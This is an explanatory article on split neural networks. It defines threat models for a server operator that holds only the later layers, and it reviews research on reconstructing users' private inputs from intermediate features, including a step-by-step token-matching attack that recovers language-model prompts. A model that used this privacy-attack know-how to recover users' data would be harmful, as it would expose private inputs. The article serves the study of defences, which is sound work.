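# Split models run by a third-party server that cannot query the client: the threat model and what attacks it permits

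## How a model is split and who runs each part

A split neural network is a model whose layers run on two machines. The first layers run on a device that belongs to whoever has the data, such as a phone, a car or a hospital's computer, and the remaining layers run on a server. The device sends the output of its last layer to the server, which finishes the computation. Engineers call this split computing, split inference or collaborative inference. They adopted it mainly to save time and battery power, but it also appeals for privacy because the original input, such as a photograph or a sentence, never leaves the device. How much privacy it gives depends on who runs the server and what that operator knows about the device's layers. One of the weakest possible operators has only the server's layers and cannot try inputs on the device's layers.

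### The cut

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The data owner, or client, runs the first layers, f (the client half), and the server runs the rest, g (the server half). Given a private input x, the client computes z = f(x) and sends z to the server. The server then computes y = g(z), which is the model's answer. The numbers in z are the split features, also called smashed data, activations or intermediate representations.

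Cutting the model does not change what it computes. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) explains that in convolutional networks, the standard design for images, each stage's output is the complete input to the next, so the network can be cut between any two stages as long as the order and the parameters stay the same.

LeNet, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, is a convenient example. Its input is a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels. The first layer slides six small filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the 25 pixels beneath it by 25 learned weights and adds up the results. This produces six filtered copies of the digit. One might be bright along vertical edges and another along horizontal ones. A pooling layer then halves the height and width of each copy by averaging neighbouring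 values. The layer sizes below come from *Convolutional Neural Networks (LeNet)*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

| Cut after | Shape of z | Numbers sent |
|---|---|---|
| no layer (the raw image) | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| first convolution | 6 × 28 × 28 | 4,704 |
| first pooling | 6 × 14 × 14 | 1,176 |
| second convolution | 16 × 10 × 10 | 1,600 |
| second pooling | 16 × 5 × 5 | 400 |
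| first fully connected layer | 120 | 120 |

In *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, He, Zhang and Lee cut a LeNet after either the first or the second convolution. They consider both cuts realistic, because devices in practice run a few convolutional layers and leave the heavy fully connected ones to the cloud. With the first cut, the client sends six times as many numbers as the image has pixels, and these numbers keep the image's layout. The server runs the remaining layers and outputs ten scores, one per digit.

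### Why people split models

The first argument for splitting models was that uploads were slow. In *Neurosurgeon*, Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017) timed the image classifier AlexNet on a 152 KB picture. The computation took 6 milliseconds on a server's graphics processor and 81 on a mobile one, but sending the picture took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, 180 over LTE and 870 over 3G. If the whole model ran in the cloud, the transfer therefore took over 94% of the total time. AlexNet's early convolutions make the data larger, as in LeNet, and its pooling layers then shrink it by up to 4.7 times. A well-placed cut therefore sends less data than the original picture and leaves most of the computation to the server.

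Neurosurgeon is a scheduler that finds such a cut automatically. Across eight applications it made responses 3.1 times faster on average than the cloud-only arrangement and reduced the device's energy use by 59.5%. *Where Should Models Run?* (2026) still lists lower latency, lower energy use and sending less raw data as the reasons to split. The gains it quotes are Neurosurgeon's best cases (40.7 times faster, 94.7% less energy), which are far above the averages.

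Memory is the main constraint for language models, because those with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters do not fit on consumer hardware. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual solution, in which the client keeps the embedding layer and a few of the layers after it, and servers hold the rest. The embedding layer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers.

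Where to cut is a matter of trading these costs against each other. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, measured three cuts in image networks:

- An early cut in a VGG network put 8.9 MiB of weights on the device and sent 256 KB per image.
- A slightly later cut in the same network halved the traffic to 128 KB. It needed 13.4 MiB of weights and about 25% more energy, with almost no change in latency.
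- A very deep cut in a different network, IR-152, sent only 32 KB, but it put 185 MiB on the device and used over six times the energy of the first.

A weak device thus pulls the cut towards the input, which is also where z retains most of the input's detail.

The remaining reason to split a model is to keep raw data local, which may be the main reason for hospitals or law firms. Encrypting the connection protects z only in transit, because the server needs z in readable form to compute g. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they are slow and need a lot of traffic. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) cites one such system that needs 25 minutes and 90 GiB of traffic to produce a single token with GPT-2, a small language model by present standards. Splitting adds very little time or traffic by comparison, but it doesn't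 guarantee that the input stays private, and attackers can often rebuild an input from its split features.

### Finished models, models in training, and the U-shape

In split inference the model is finished. Features go up, an answer comes down, and the weights of f and g stay fixed.

Split training uses the same cut while the weights are still changing. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018), in *Split learning for health*, proposed it for hospitals that want a shared diagnostic model but may not pool their patients' images. One round goes as follows:

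1. The client runs a batch of images through f and sends the split features to the server, together with the labels (the correct diagnoses).
2. The server runs g, compares the result with the labels and computes the loss L, a number that measures the error.
3. The server works backwards through its own layers, updates them, and arrives at the gradient ∂L/∂z, which describes how the loss would change if each split feature changed slightly. It returns this gradient and nothing else.
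4. The client continues backwards through f. If θ stands for the weights of f, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

and the client adjusts θ accordingly.

The client can compute the first factor by itself, but the server supplies the second. The server can therefore influence f during split training, which it cannot do during split inference.

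Splitting the model greatly reduces the client's computation. In a comparison that Vepakomma and colleagues report, with 100 clients training an image classifier, each client did 0.15 teraflops of computation with a split model, against 29.4 under federated learning, where every client trains a full copy of the model and shares its updates. The split model required more traffic per client, 6 GB against 3 GB, but with 500 clients it required less, 1.2 GB against 2.4 GB.

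Both arrangements so far are two-part splits, and in both the server learns more than z. It sees the answers during inference and the labels during training. If the label is a patient's disease status, revealing it may be unacceptable by itself. Vepakomma and colleagues also describe a U-shaped split, in which the client keeps the last layers as well as the first. If h stands for those last layers, the model is y = h(g(f(x))), and the server holds only g. It receives z, returns g(z), and sees neither inputs nor labels. During training, the client computes the loss and sends a gradient back to the server. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, say this split doubles the communication per training step, since features and gradients each cross the network twice.

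The same survey explains why the U-shape matters especially for text. A language model learns to predict the next token, so its labels are the input text shifted by one position. If a client fine-tunes a language model in a two-part split and sends its labels to the server, the server can read the text without an attack.

In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) built a U-shaped split of Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 layers. A local graphics card runs the embedding, the first two layers, the last two layers and the output step that picks the next token. This local part uses 2.0 GB of memory. A rented card in the cloud runs the 28 layers in between. The split features for each token are 4,096 two-byte numbers, or about 8 KB. Each step of text generation needs a round trip to the cloud, which took about 80 milliseconds.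 The system produced 8.7 to 9.3 tokens per second, helped by a technique that sometimes settles several tokens in one trip.

### Data owner, developer, operator

A split model involves three roles. The data owner has the private input and runs f. The model developer trained or adapted the model and decided where to split it. The server operator controls the machines that run g. Diagrams usually show only a client and a server, which combines the developer and the operator into a single "service provider". The distinction matters for privacy because a developer who also runs the server has the weights of f, while an outside hosting company may have received only g.

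Yuan and colleagues argue that a model's developer and its operator are often different parties, and they designed their protocol, STIP, for that situation. They cite their own experience with two services. One is a university chatbot for campus security, which uses a database of analysed surveillance video to answer questions from students and security officers, such as whether anything abnormal happened during a certain period. The other is an assistant for a car manufacturer, which describes the scene in video frames from inside the cabin so that the car can, for instance, suggest music to suit a passenger's expression. For each service, the team fine-tuned a model with openly published weights on its own data. It had enough computing power for that, but not for long-term service to either the chatbot's few hundred users or the car assistant's hundreds of thousands, so it turned to third-party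 cloud platforms. Yuan and colleagues add that OpenAI, a far larger developer, served ChatGPT from Microsoft's cloud.

They also assume that the developer and operator do not collude, because the developer owns the fine-tuned weights and has a commercial interest in protecting them from the operator. This is a decent reason to expect that a developer will not hand over f. It is weaker for their own two services, since both models began as public downloads and only the fine-tuning was secret.

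Yuan and colleagues concede that this setup is a poor fit for a cloud company that builds its own models, such as Google. The company could separate its model developers from its hosting staff, but outside customers cannot check that the two groups stay separate. Without that separation, the setup has only two parties.

Later papers disagree about how common the separation is. *CENTAUR* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adopts it and calls it common among real providers, but the support it cites is the STIP paper itself, so it adds little independent evidence. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) calls the three-party trust model too rigid for many cloud scenarios. Both papers seem to generalise from the deployments they have in mind, and a count of real ones would help more than either judgement. There is less dispute that a developer who rents servers gives up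 some control. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, notes that such a developer neither knows nor decides who has access to the infrastructure. "The operator" may therefore include a curious employee of the hosting company, or an intruder.

Other deployments combine the roles differently. In the hospital scheme, the data owners train f themselves on their own premises. In Cunningham's system, an organisation with private text would customise its local layers and rent the rest of the computation, so the data owner would also do part of the developer's work.

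### Measuring a reconstruction

To say how well an attack works, researchers compare the reconstructed input x̂ with the true input x. For images the simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all n pixels of the squared difference:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

Lower values mean a closer reconstruction. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where higher is closer:

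$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. With pixels between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 dB, and an MSE of 0.1 gives 10 dB.

MSE and PSNR treat every pixel separately, so a slight overall change in brightness can cost as much as a smeared outline. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead. For windows a and b, with mean brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σ_ab,

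$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for an image is the average over its windows, and identical images score 1.

PSNR and SSIM can rank attacks differently. On handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues ran one attack that scored 16.8 dB with an SSIM of 0.60 and another that scored 15.3 dB with an SSIM of 0.67. MSE figures are also hard to compare between experiments. The paper's digit results fit the formula above with MAX = 1, but for colour photographs it reports an MSE of 0.0115 and a PSNR of 24.2 dB, while the formula gives 19.4 dB for that MSE. Summing the error over the three colour channels instead of averaging it would explain the gap.

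A reconstruction score also needs a baseline. He et al. count a reconstruction as good above 10 dB or above an SSIM of 0.3, because they found the images recognisable at those values. But 10 dB is easy to reach on the MNIST digits they used. Their pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a blank image with every pixel set to 0.13 scores slightly over 10 dB.

For text, the usual measure is the share of tokens the attacker recovers exactly and in the right position. Cunningham reports about 59% when the client keeps two layers before the cut and about 35% when it keeps eight. Luo and colleagues use ROUGE-L, a looser score that gives credit for words in the right order even if their positions have shifted. Both scores give the word "the" as much weight as a password, but Belikov and Fedotov worry about the exposure of names, dates and credentials. An attack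 that recovers a third of the tokens may have found all of these or none.

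## What the server-only adversary sees, knows and may do

A reconstruction score is hard to interpret without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker had to work with. Recovering a third of a prompt's tokens is a poor result for a server that knows every weight of the client half, but it is worrying if the server has never seen those weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by their stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its six capabilities include control of the training data and permission to query the model, but not observation of the numbers inside the model, which a server in a split model receives during normal operation. That server therefore needs a slightly different description, with five parts: its goal, its observations, its knowledge of the model, its permitted actions and its data.

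### The five parts

The server's goal here is to recover x, the particular photograph or prompt that a client put through f. He and colleagues define privacy just as narrowly, leaving out membership (whether a given record was in the training set). *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) also considers a server that infers single attributes of the private data. *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a server that tries to make the model give wrong answers. It makes adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that lead to a false prediction. One motive given in the paper is insurance fraud through a medical diagnosis system.

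Input reconstruction is usually called model inversion, but papers use that term for different goals. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as recovering training data or sensitive characteristics that the model represents. *Ensembler* (Liu and Xiong, 2024) uses it for recovering one input during inference and warns that other papers use it for recovering the training set.

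What the server observes besides z depends on the split, since a U-shaped split withholds the answers and the labels. Zhu, Luo and colleagues, in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, make this explicit by writing the attack A as a function of everything the server holds. For the two-part split they write

$$\hat{X} = A(Y, Z, \theta_g, D')$$

and for the U-shaped split

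$$\hat{X}, \hat{Y} = A(Z, \theta_g, \nabla, D')$$

Here X is a batch of private inputs, Y their labels, Z their split features, θ_g the weights of g, D′ the server's own data and ∇ the gradient from the client's last layers. If the labels move to the client, the server no longer receives Y and has to guess it.

The server knows g completely but may know all, some or none of f. It might know f's architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) without the weights, or only the task that f and g perform together. In *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) treat knowledge of the task and exposure of the architecture as separate assumptions. They add that some attacks also rely on the server using the same optimiser (the rule for updating weights) as the client. Liu and Xiong assume the server knows the architecture of the whole model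 but not necessarily the training settings or "engineering tricks" behind it.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, but the term doesn't specify how much the server knows. In Fan and Wang (2026), *What Does the Server See?*, the server may not alter any predicted token, but it has every weight of the language model, including the client's layers, and it recovers nearly all of the user's prompt. A server without those weights could follow the same protocol and be a much weaker attacker.

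Finally, the server may have its own data. These data may come from the same distribution as the private inputs, the same general domain, or a less related source, and they may or may not have labels. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), a paper on reconstructing training images, the client trains on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the server has 5,000 images from a related set, CINIC-10, none of which are in CIFAR-10. For faces, the client has CelebA and the server has 10,000 pictures from FFHQ, a different collection.

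An attacker that owns such data may still need to query the client. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) describes an attacker with "auxiliary data" as the realistic server threat. This attacker runs its images through the client's real layers and trains a decoder on the resulting pairs, so it needs f itself or permission to query it. A server with the same images but no access to f could not build that training set.

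### The strict case

The weakest adversary in this family has the following problem. A client holds private inputs x₁, …, xₙ and computes zᵢ = f(xᵢ) for each. The server receives the stream Z = (z₁, …, zₙ). It knows the weights θ_g and has public inputs X′ = {x′₁, …, x′ₘ}, which resemble the private ones but do not include them. It must produce

$$\hat{x}_i = A(z_i;\, Z,\, \theta_g,\, X')$$

without ever holding a matched pair, meaning an x together with the f(x) that the real client half computed from it. For the private inputs the server has the features and lacks the inputs. For the public ones it has the inputs and lacks the features. It also follows the protocol, and it knows neither the weights nor the architecture of f. Someone who does hold xᵢ, such as the researcher running the experiment, then scores x̂ᵢ with one of the measures from the previous section.

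An experimenter should declare anything else the server is given, such as labels for X′ or for the private inputs, the architecture of f, or a record of how g changed during training. Each of these can make an attack work that would otherwise fail. For instance, labels on the public data let the server check whether a substitute client feeding g produces correct answers, which unlabelled images do not directly allow.

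The ban on matched pairs is broader than a ban on queries. A query gives the server a matched pair for an input it chooses, but the server could also get pairs through a leak, without choosing the inputs. Pasquini and colleagues criticise earlier work on defences for assuming such leaked pairs, and they exclude them from their own threat model.

### White-box, black-box and query-free

He and colleagues sort attackers into three grades by their access to the client half:

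- A white-box attacker knows the structure and the parameters of f.
- A black-box attacker doesn't know f but can query it, which means sending an arbitrary input to the device and seeing the features that come out.
- A query-free attacker neither knows f nor may query it.

In all three grades, the server follows the protocol and sees only z from inside the device. He et al. let the black-box and query-free attackers collect samples of the same type as the training data, such as arbitrary faces for a face-recognition model. They describe the query-free attacker as having the minimum capability.

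These grades rank access, not attack results. In He and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the black-box attack had a higher PSNR than the white-box attack at both cuts. Knowing the weights of f is still no disadvantage, because anyone who has them can run f on as many inputs as they like and so carry out the black-box attack too. The black-box method trained a decoder on real digits, whereas the white-box method searched for an image whose features matched z, with at most a general preference for smooth images. Hoefler and colleagues similarly found that a decoder trained on as few as 100 images outperformed their white-box search. A weak result from one white-box method therefore doesn't show the most that a white-box attacker can do.

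Other authors use the same three names differently. Liu and Xiong's black-box attacker has unlimited queries but no information about the model or its training data, so it lacks the sample data that He and colleagues allow. Liu and Xiong's query-free attacker may have any auxiliary information except the weights of the client's layers. Their term therefore covers He and colleagues' weakest attacker and also a server close to white-box, which knows the architecture and has the whole training set.

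### Six adversaries without queries

The works below all deny the server queries to f. They agree on little else.

| Work | Stage and split | Goal | Knowledge of f | Server's own data | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | inference, two-part | input | none | same type as the training data, with labels | follows the protocol |
| Liu and Xiong | inference, U-shaped | input | architecture | same distribution as the training data | follows the protocol |
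| Zhu and colleagues | training, both splits | inputs, and labels in the U-shape | architecture at first, later only input and output sizes | similar but disjoint, with labels | follows the protocol |
| *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* | training, two-part | inputs | none | same domain, shifted distribution, no labels needed | follows the protocol |
| Pasquini and colleagues | training, both splits | inputs and attributes | none, and the task is unknown | same domain, no labels | forges gradients |
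| Fan and colleagues | training, U-shaped | adversarial examples | none, and only the kind of task is known | possibly dissimilar, no labels | alters gradients |

Some of these adversaries are clearly weaker than others. The server in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* does not need the labels that Zhu and colleagues' server needs, and its data are less similar to the client's. But most pairs cannot be ranked this way. Fan and colleagues' server knows only that the task involves images, perhaps from the design of g, and not what the classes are. It has less information than Zhu and colleagues' server, but it may tamper with training, which theirs may not. An experiment with one of these two servers therefore does not show what the other could do.

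The data assumption is particularly easy to get wrong. In He and colleagues' threat model, the server has samples "similar in type to the training data". But their formula for training the substitute client uses labelled examples from a set S, which their table of notation defines as the target model's training set. If the experiment used S itself, the server had much better data than the threat model suggests. Liu and Xiong read the paper this way, describing the attacker as a server with information about the architecture and the training set.

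Researchers also disagree about what data the server needs for PCAT, a training-time attack by Gao and Zhang in which the server trains a "pseudo-client" without making queries. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* describes PCAT as dependent on part of the private dataset and gives it 5% of CIFAR-10 for a comparison. Zhu and colleagues say only that its data can be a subset of the private data, and they class it under the same threat model as their own attack, which uses entirely separate data. Zhou and colleagues say it requires a small labelled dataset for the same task.

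A server could have no data of its own. According to Zhu and colleagues, UnSplit, another training-time attack, needs the architecture of f but no public inputs. They found that every attack in their comparison assumed either some knowledge of the client's model or some data resembling the client's. They left open whether an attack could succeed with neither. That question doesn't cover the strict case, where the server has public inputs but not the architecture.

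"No queries" thus names one restriction on one of the five parts. A usable threat model has to fill in the other four.

### The comparison with breaking ciphers

Cryptographers also classify attacks by what the attacker can obtain, and their classes fit split models fairly well if x is treated as the plaintext and z as the ciphertext. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has intercepted messages and general knowledge of what people write, such as the language and its letter frequencies. This resembles the strict case, with public data in place of the letter frequencies. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker also has some messages in both forms, which corresponds to having leaked matched pairs. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can have any message encrypted, just as a black-box attacker can obtain f(x) for any x.

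Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and lacks only the key. If the architecture of f is the algorithm and its weights are the key, then Liu and Xiong's server fits this assumption, and a server that doesn't know the architecture knows less than the usual attacker. Pasquini and colleagues call the protection from hiding the client half "security through obscurity". They argue that neural networks are naturally prone to inversion because they are smooth functions.

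The comparison with encryption starts to fail because ciphertext should reveal nothing useful without the key, whereas z has to carry whatever is needed for the task f was trained for. In a standard test for encryption, the attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one, and has to say which it was. With a good cipher, the attacker can only guess. Now suppose a split model tells cats from dogs, and the two inputs are a photograph of each. The server computes g(z) and reads off the answer. A two-part split therefore fails this test whenever the model works properly, whatever the weights of f. A U-shaped split hides the final answer, but if f adds no randomness, the same input always produces the same z, so the server can at least tell when a client sends the same input twice.

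The server also holds g, while an eavesdropper on an encrypted line has nothing comparable. The developer trained g to process the real client's features, so g carries information about how f arranges them. The server can test a substitute for f by connecting it to g and running labelled public data through the two. Poor answers show that the substitute is flawed, but good answers are weaker evidence that it matches f, since a substitute can work well with g without copying f.

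Attack success is also defined differently than in cryptography. Cryptographers consider a scheme broken if an attacker learns anything about the plaintext beyond what they already knew. A split model has to leak some information to produce an answer, so researchers instead measure how close x̂ comes to x. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of formal security proofs that cryptographers have for many of their algorithms.

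### Hard cases

During split training, the server can return a false gradient, and the client then updates f in a direction the server chose. This is not a query, because the next features still come from private inputs, and the server has neither selected an x nor gained a matched pair. But it has gained influence over f, which a query never provides and which may be more useful. In the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server pushes f towards a feature space that it designed and already knows how to invert, so it no longer needs pairs from the original f.

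A server that adds a term of its own to the gradient it returns remains query-free but is no longer honest-but-curious. Fan and colleagues say their attacker avoids violating the training rules because clients would easily detect it, yet they let it add such a term because, they say, clients can't notice. The protocol doesn't allow this change, whether or not clients can detect it, so their server is an active adversary.

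Submitting an input without seeing its features is not a query either, in the sense used here. NIST defines query access differently, as submitting inputs to a model and receiving predictions. An ordinary customer of a split service has that kind of access without seeing z. In Fan and colleagues' scenario, the server gives its layers to the clients once training ends, and the clients deploy the complete model. The attacker then needs someone to submit a doctored image, but the former server receives no features.

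If the attacker submits an input while it is still running the server, the features of that input will arrive in its own stream, mixed with everyone else's. If it can pick them out, it has a matched pair for an input it chose, which amounts to a query. In a two-part split this may be easy. The attacker poses as a customer, submits x, receives the answer y, and searches the server's log for a z with g(z) = y. If y is only the word "cat", thousands of entries might fit, but a full list of scores or a long passage of text could single out one. In a U-shaped split the server doesn't know the final answers, but the time of arrival might still reveal which features belong to x. A server is therefore query-free only if the features are hidden from customers and the server cannot link a submission to its features.

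Text generation creates a less obvious problem because it gives the server matched pairs of tokens and features. In the two-part protocol that Fan and Wang describe, the server picks the next token, the model appends it to the text, and every later step uses the same split. The client half therefore processes a token that the server already knows, and the server receives the features. An honest server gets such a pair for almost every token it generates. The pair is exact if the client half is only an embedding layer. If the client half has more layers, the features also depend on the private text before the token, which makes the pair less clean but still useful. A server that replaced its predicted token with one it wanted to test would be querying the client outright.

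Fan and Wang's server gains nothing from this, since it already knows all the weights. It matters for a server that is supposed to lack matched pairs, because a two-part text generator of this kind falls outside the strict case even if every party follows the protocol. Cunningham's U-shaped system avoids the problem because the client picks each token and keeps it.

A server that watches features during training doesn't choose the inputs, so it isn't querying the client. After t updates the client half is some function f_t, and the server receives f_t(x), so the same photograph produces different features each time it is used. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes their task harder than attacking a finished model. The attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* handles the changes by training a substitute client alongside the real one and then inverting only the features from the final iteration.

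But a server present during training may also see labels, and it can keep every version of g, which a later host could not. *LightSplit* (2026), a paper on a defence for split training, attributes the success of Zhu and colleagues' attack partly to g, which retains information about the distribution of the private data because it was trained together with f. Any host that receives the finished weights gets part of that information, but not the earlier versions of g or the features sent during training. Neither stage is easier to attack in every respect, and a description of the strict case needs to state whether f is fixed and whether the server was present while f was changing.

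## When a server really cannot query the client

A threat model can rule out queries by definition, but in a real deployment something has to prevent them. The strict case depends on four premises about the people and software around the server:

- Separation: the operator did not develop the client half and does not collude with whoever did.
- Secrecy: nobody has published the client half, and outsiders cannot download it.
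- No enrolment: the operator cannot join the service as an ordinary user.
- No known plaintexts: the operator never learns the input behind features it has recorded.

If any one of the premises fails, the server is no longer in the strict case. The premises also have to hold for as long as the server keeps its logs, because if f leaks next year, the operator can use the leaked weights on features it recorded today.

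### How each premise fails

If the developer gives the server the weights of f, the server becomes a white-box attacker, and the three-party setting of Yuan and colleagues no longer applies. A developer who keeps the weights private can still give the server black-box access by running the operator's images through f on request, or give it matched pairs by passing on some training images with their features. The developer may also break the separation by accident, for example by training f on the same cloud that later hosts g.

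Keeping f secret is impossible if it comes from a public download, and some systems need the server to have it anyway. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PETAL, in which several servers run one language model together. Each server needs all the weights to choose which layers to host.

A secret client half may also be a lightly modified public one. Dong and colleagues observe that fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so its features stay close to those of the public base model. An attacker that identifies the base can use it in place of the secret model to run a white-box attack. Dong and colleagues identify the base with autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. Each autoencoder learns to rebuild the features of one public model and rebuilds unfamiliar features badly, so the one with the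 lowest error indicates the base. Their attacker queries the target to get features for this test, but a server that can't query could probably run it on the features in its log.

Enrolment gives the operator a device with f on it. The operator then has black-box access, because it can choose an input, run the client software and read the features on its own server. If it can also extract the weights from the device, it has white-box access. For text, black-box access can be almost as good. Dong and colleagues trained a translation-style model on pairs of inputs and features obtained by querying. It reached a token F1 score (a measure of overlap between recovered and true tokens) of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, which they call comparable to their white-box attack.

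Yuan and colleagues consider this risk for their own protocol, STIP. The client half in STIP is an embedding layer followed by a secret permutation π, which reorders the numbers in each token's embedding. A cloud operator posing as a user would receive both, and could then read the data of every other user with the same π. Their remedy is to deploy several copies of the model with different permutations, in the extreme case one per user, so that enrolling helps the operator only against users who share its client half.

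Known plaintexts are harder to exclude because users control them. A user might post a prompt online, or an app might put the same published instruction before every prompt. If the operator can work out which features belong to the text, perhaps from its length, it has pairs of text and features, though it did not choose the text. This places the operator between a query-free and a black-box attacker.

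The number of pairs the server needs depends on f. For STIP's permutation, one is usually enough. If the server knows that the embedding (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) arrived as (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), it can see where each number went. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this would expose all the user's later embeddings, and recommend changing the permutations periodically or even after every use. A single pair reveals much less about a client half with several neural layers, but Hoefler and colleagues still needed only 100 images for a good decoder.

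### A hospital, a car maker and a phone app

The premises hold to very different degrees in practice. The last column below gives the access that a determined operator could probably get.

| Deployment | Separation | Secrecy | No enrolment | No known plaintexts | Probable access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with its own client half | holds | holds if the hospital keeps f private | holds | doubtful | query-free, perhaps with some pairs |
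| Car maker on a commercial cloud | holds by contract | weak, since every car contains f | fails if the operator can buy a car | fails with enrolment | black-box or white-box |
| Phone app with one client half for all | may hold | fails once someone unpacks the app | fails | fails with enrolment | white-box |
| Open-weight language model on rented machines | makes no difference | fails from the start | makes no difference | makes no difference | white-box |

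The hospital fits the strict case best. It trains f on its own premises, only its staff submit scans, and it has no reason to give the weights to a hosting company. The fit is worse if several hospitals share one client half, because any of them could leak it or run an input for the operator. The fit may also be worse if f began as a public image network, although Dong and colleagues' evidence on derived models comes from language models.

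Publishing its scans is probably the hospital's main weakness. If it sends scans through the service for two years and then releases them as a research dataset, the operator has the inputs for thousands of the features in its log. Removing patients' names doesn't prevent this, since the operator only needs the images. The operator still has to match each scan to its features, which would be harder if the dataset were shuffled and had no dates. In a two-part split, the operator could use the diagnoses to narrow the search.

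In the car maker's case, such as the cabin assistant of Yuan and colleagues, the developer and operator are separate businesses, but each of the hundreds of thousands of vehicles needs a working copy of the client half. A cloud company could buy a car, hold photographs in front of the cabin camera and record the features that reach its server. Encrypted storage in the car might keep the weights from the company, but the company would still have black-box access.

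Giving each car its own permutation would make the purchased car useless for attacking the others, but the server would need a matching copy of the model for each car. Yuan and colleagues used LLaVA-13b, which has about 13 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one copy takes 26 GB and 100,000 copies take 2.6 petabytes. The operator can't save space by generating each copy itself when needed, because it would then know the permutations. Sharing each copy among a group of cars takes less storage, but one purchased car then exposes its whole group.

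An ordinary phone app gives even less protection. The operator can install it for free, and the package contains the weights in some form. Unless the developer issues different client halves to different users, the query-free assumption holds only until the operator installs the app.

### Matching tokens when the weights are public

With an open-weight language model, the operator can download the client half from the same place the client did. This applies to Cunningham's split of Mistral 7B if the local layers keep their published weights. It then doesn't matter whether the operator can enrol as a client or collude with one. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a cloud host recovers 97.56% of prompt tokens from an unprotected model, compared with 1.34% from one protected by Talaria, the paper's defence.

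*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) explains how simple such an attack can be. The conference paper combines two 2025 preprints, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, which has the attack, and *Cascade*, which has a defence. The attack relies on the fact that current language models have a finite vocabulary and read from left to right, so that the features at position n depend only on the first n tokens.

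The host has the features z₁, …, z_N of an N-token prompt. It runs every token in the vocabulary through f as a one-token prompt and keeps the one whose features match z₁. It then puts each possible second token after the first and compares the results with z₂, and continues in this way to the end. At step n it chooses

$$\hat{x}_n = \arg\min_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \left\| f(\hat{x}_1, \ldots, \hat{x}_{n-1}, v)_n - z_n \right\|_1$$

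where 𝒱 is the vocabulary and the double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. The model Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A 50-token prompt therefore needs at most about 6.4 million trials, whereas trying whole prompts would take a number of trials with 256 digits.

Exact matches are rare because graphics processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. The host therefore accepts the first candidate whose distance falls below a threshold, which it tunes on 50 prompts of its own. It also tries the most likely candidates first, as ranked by a language model. This reduces the average search to about 100 candidates per token and the time for a 50-token prompt to about two minutes.

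Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens, with features from six depths between layers 1 and 26. They recovered every prompt perfectly from Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and between 99.7% and 100% of them from Llama 3.1 (8 billion), so the depth of the cut made almost no difference. Depth mattered much more for the white-box attacks of Dong and colleagues, which gradually adjust a guess until its features fit. On Llama 2, their token F1 fell from 88 at layer 2 to 56 at layer 32, the last layer, although they reached 86.9 on a 4,112-token medical prompt using features from the middle of Llama 3. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* also found that early layers leak more than later ones. The decline with depth thus seems to depend on the method of attack, and later features still identify the prompt.

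### Permutations and noise

Several protocols send features in a scrambled order and rely on there being far too many possible orders to try. A vector of 4,096 numbers, for example, has 4,096! possible orders. Thomas and colleagues avoid guessing the order.

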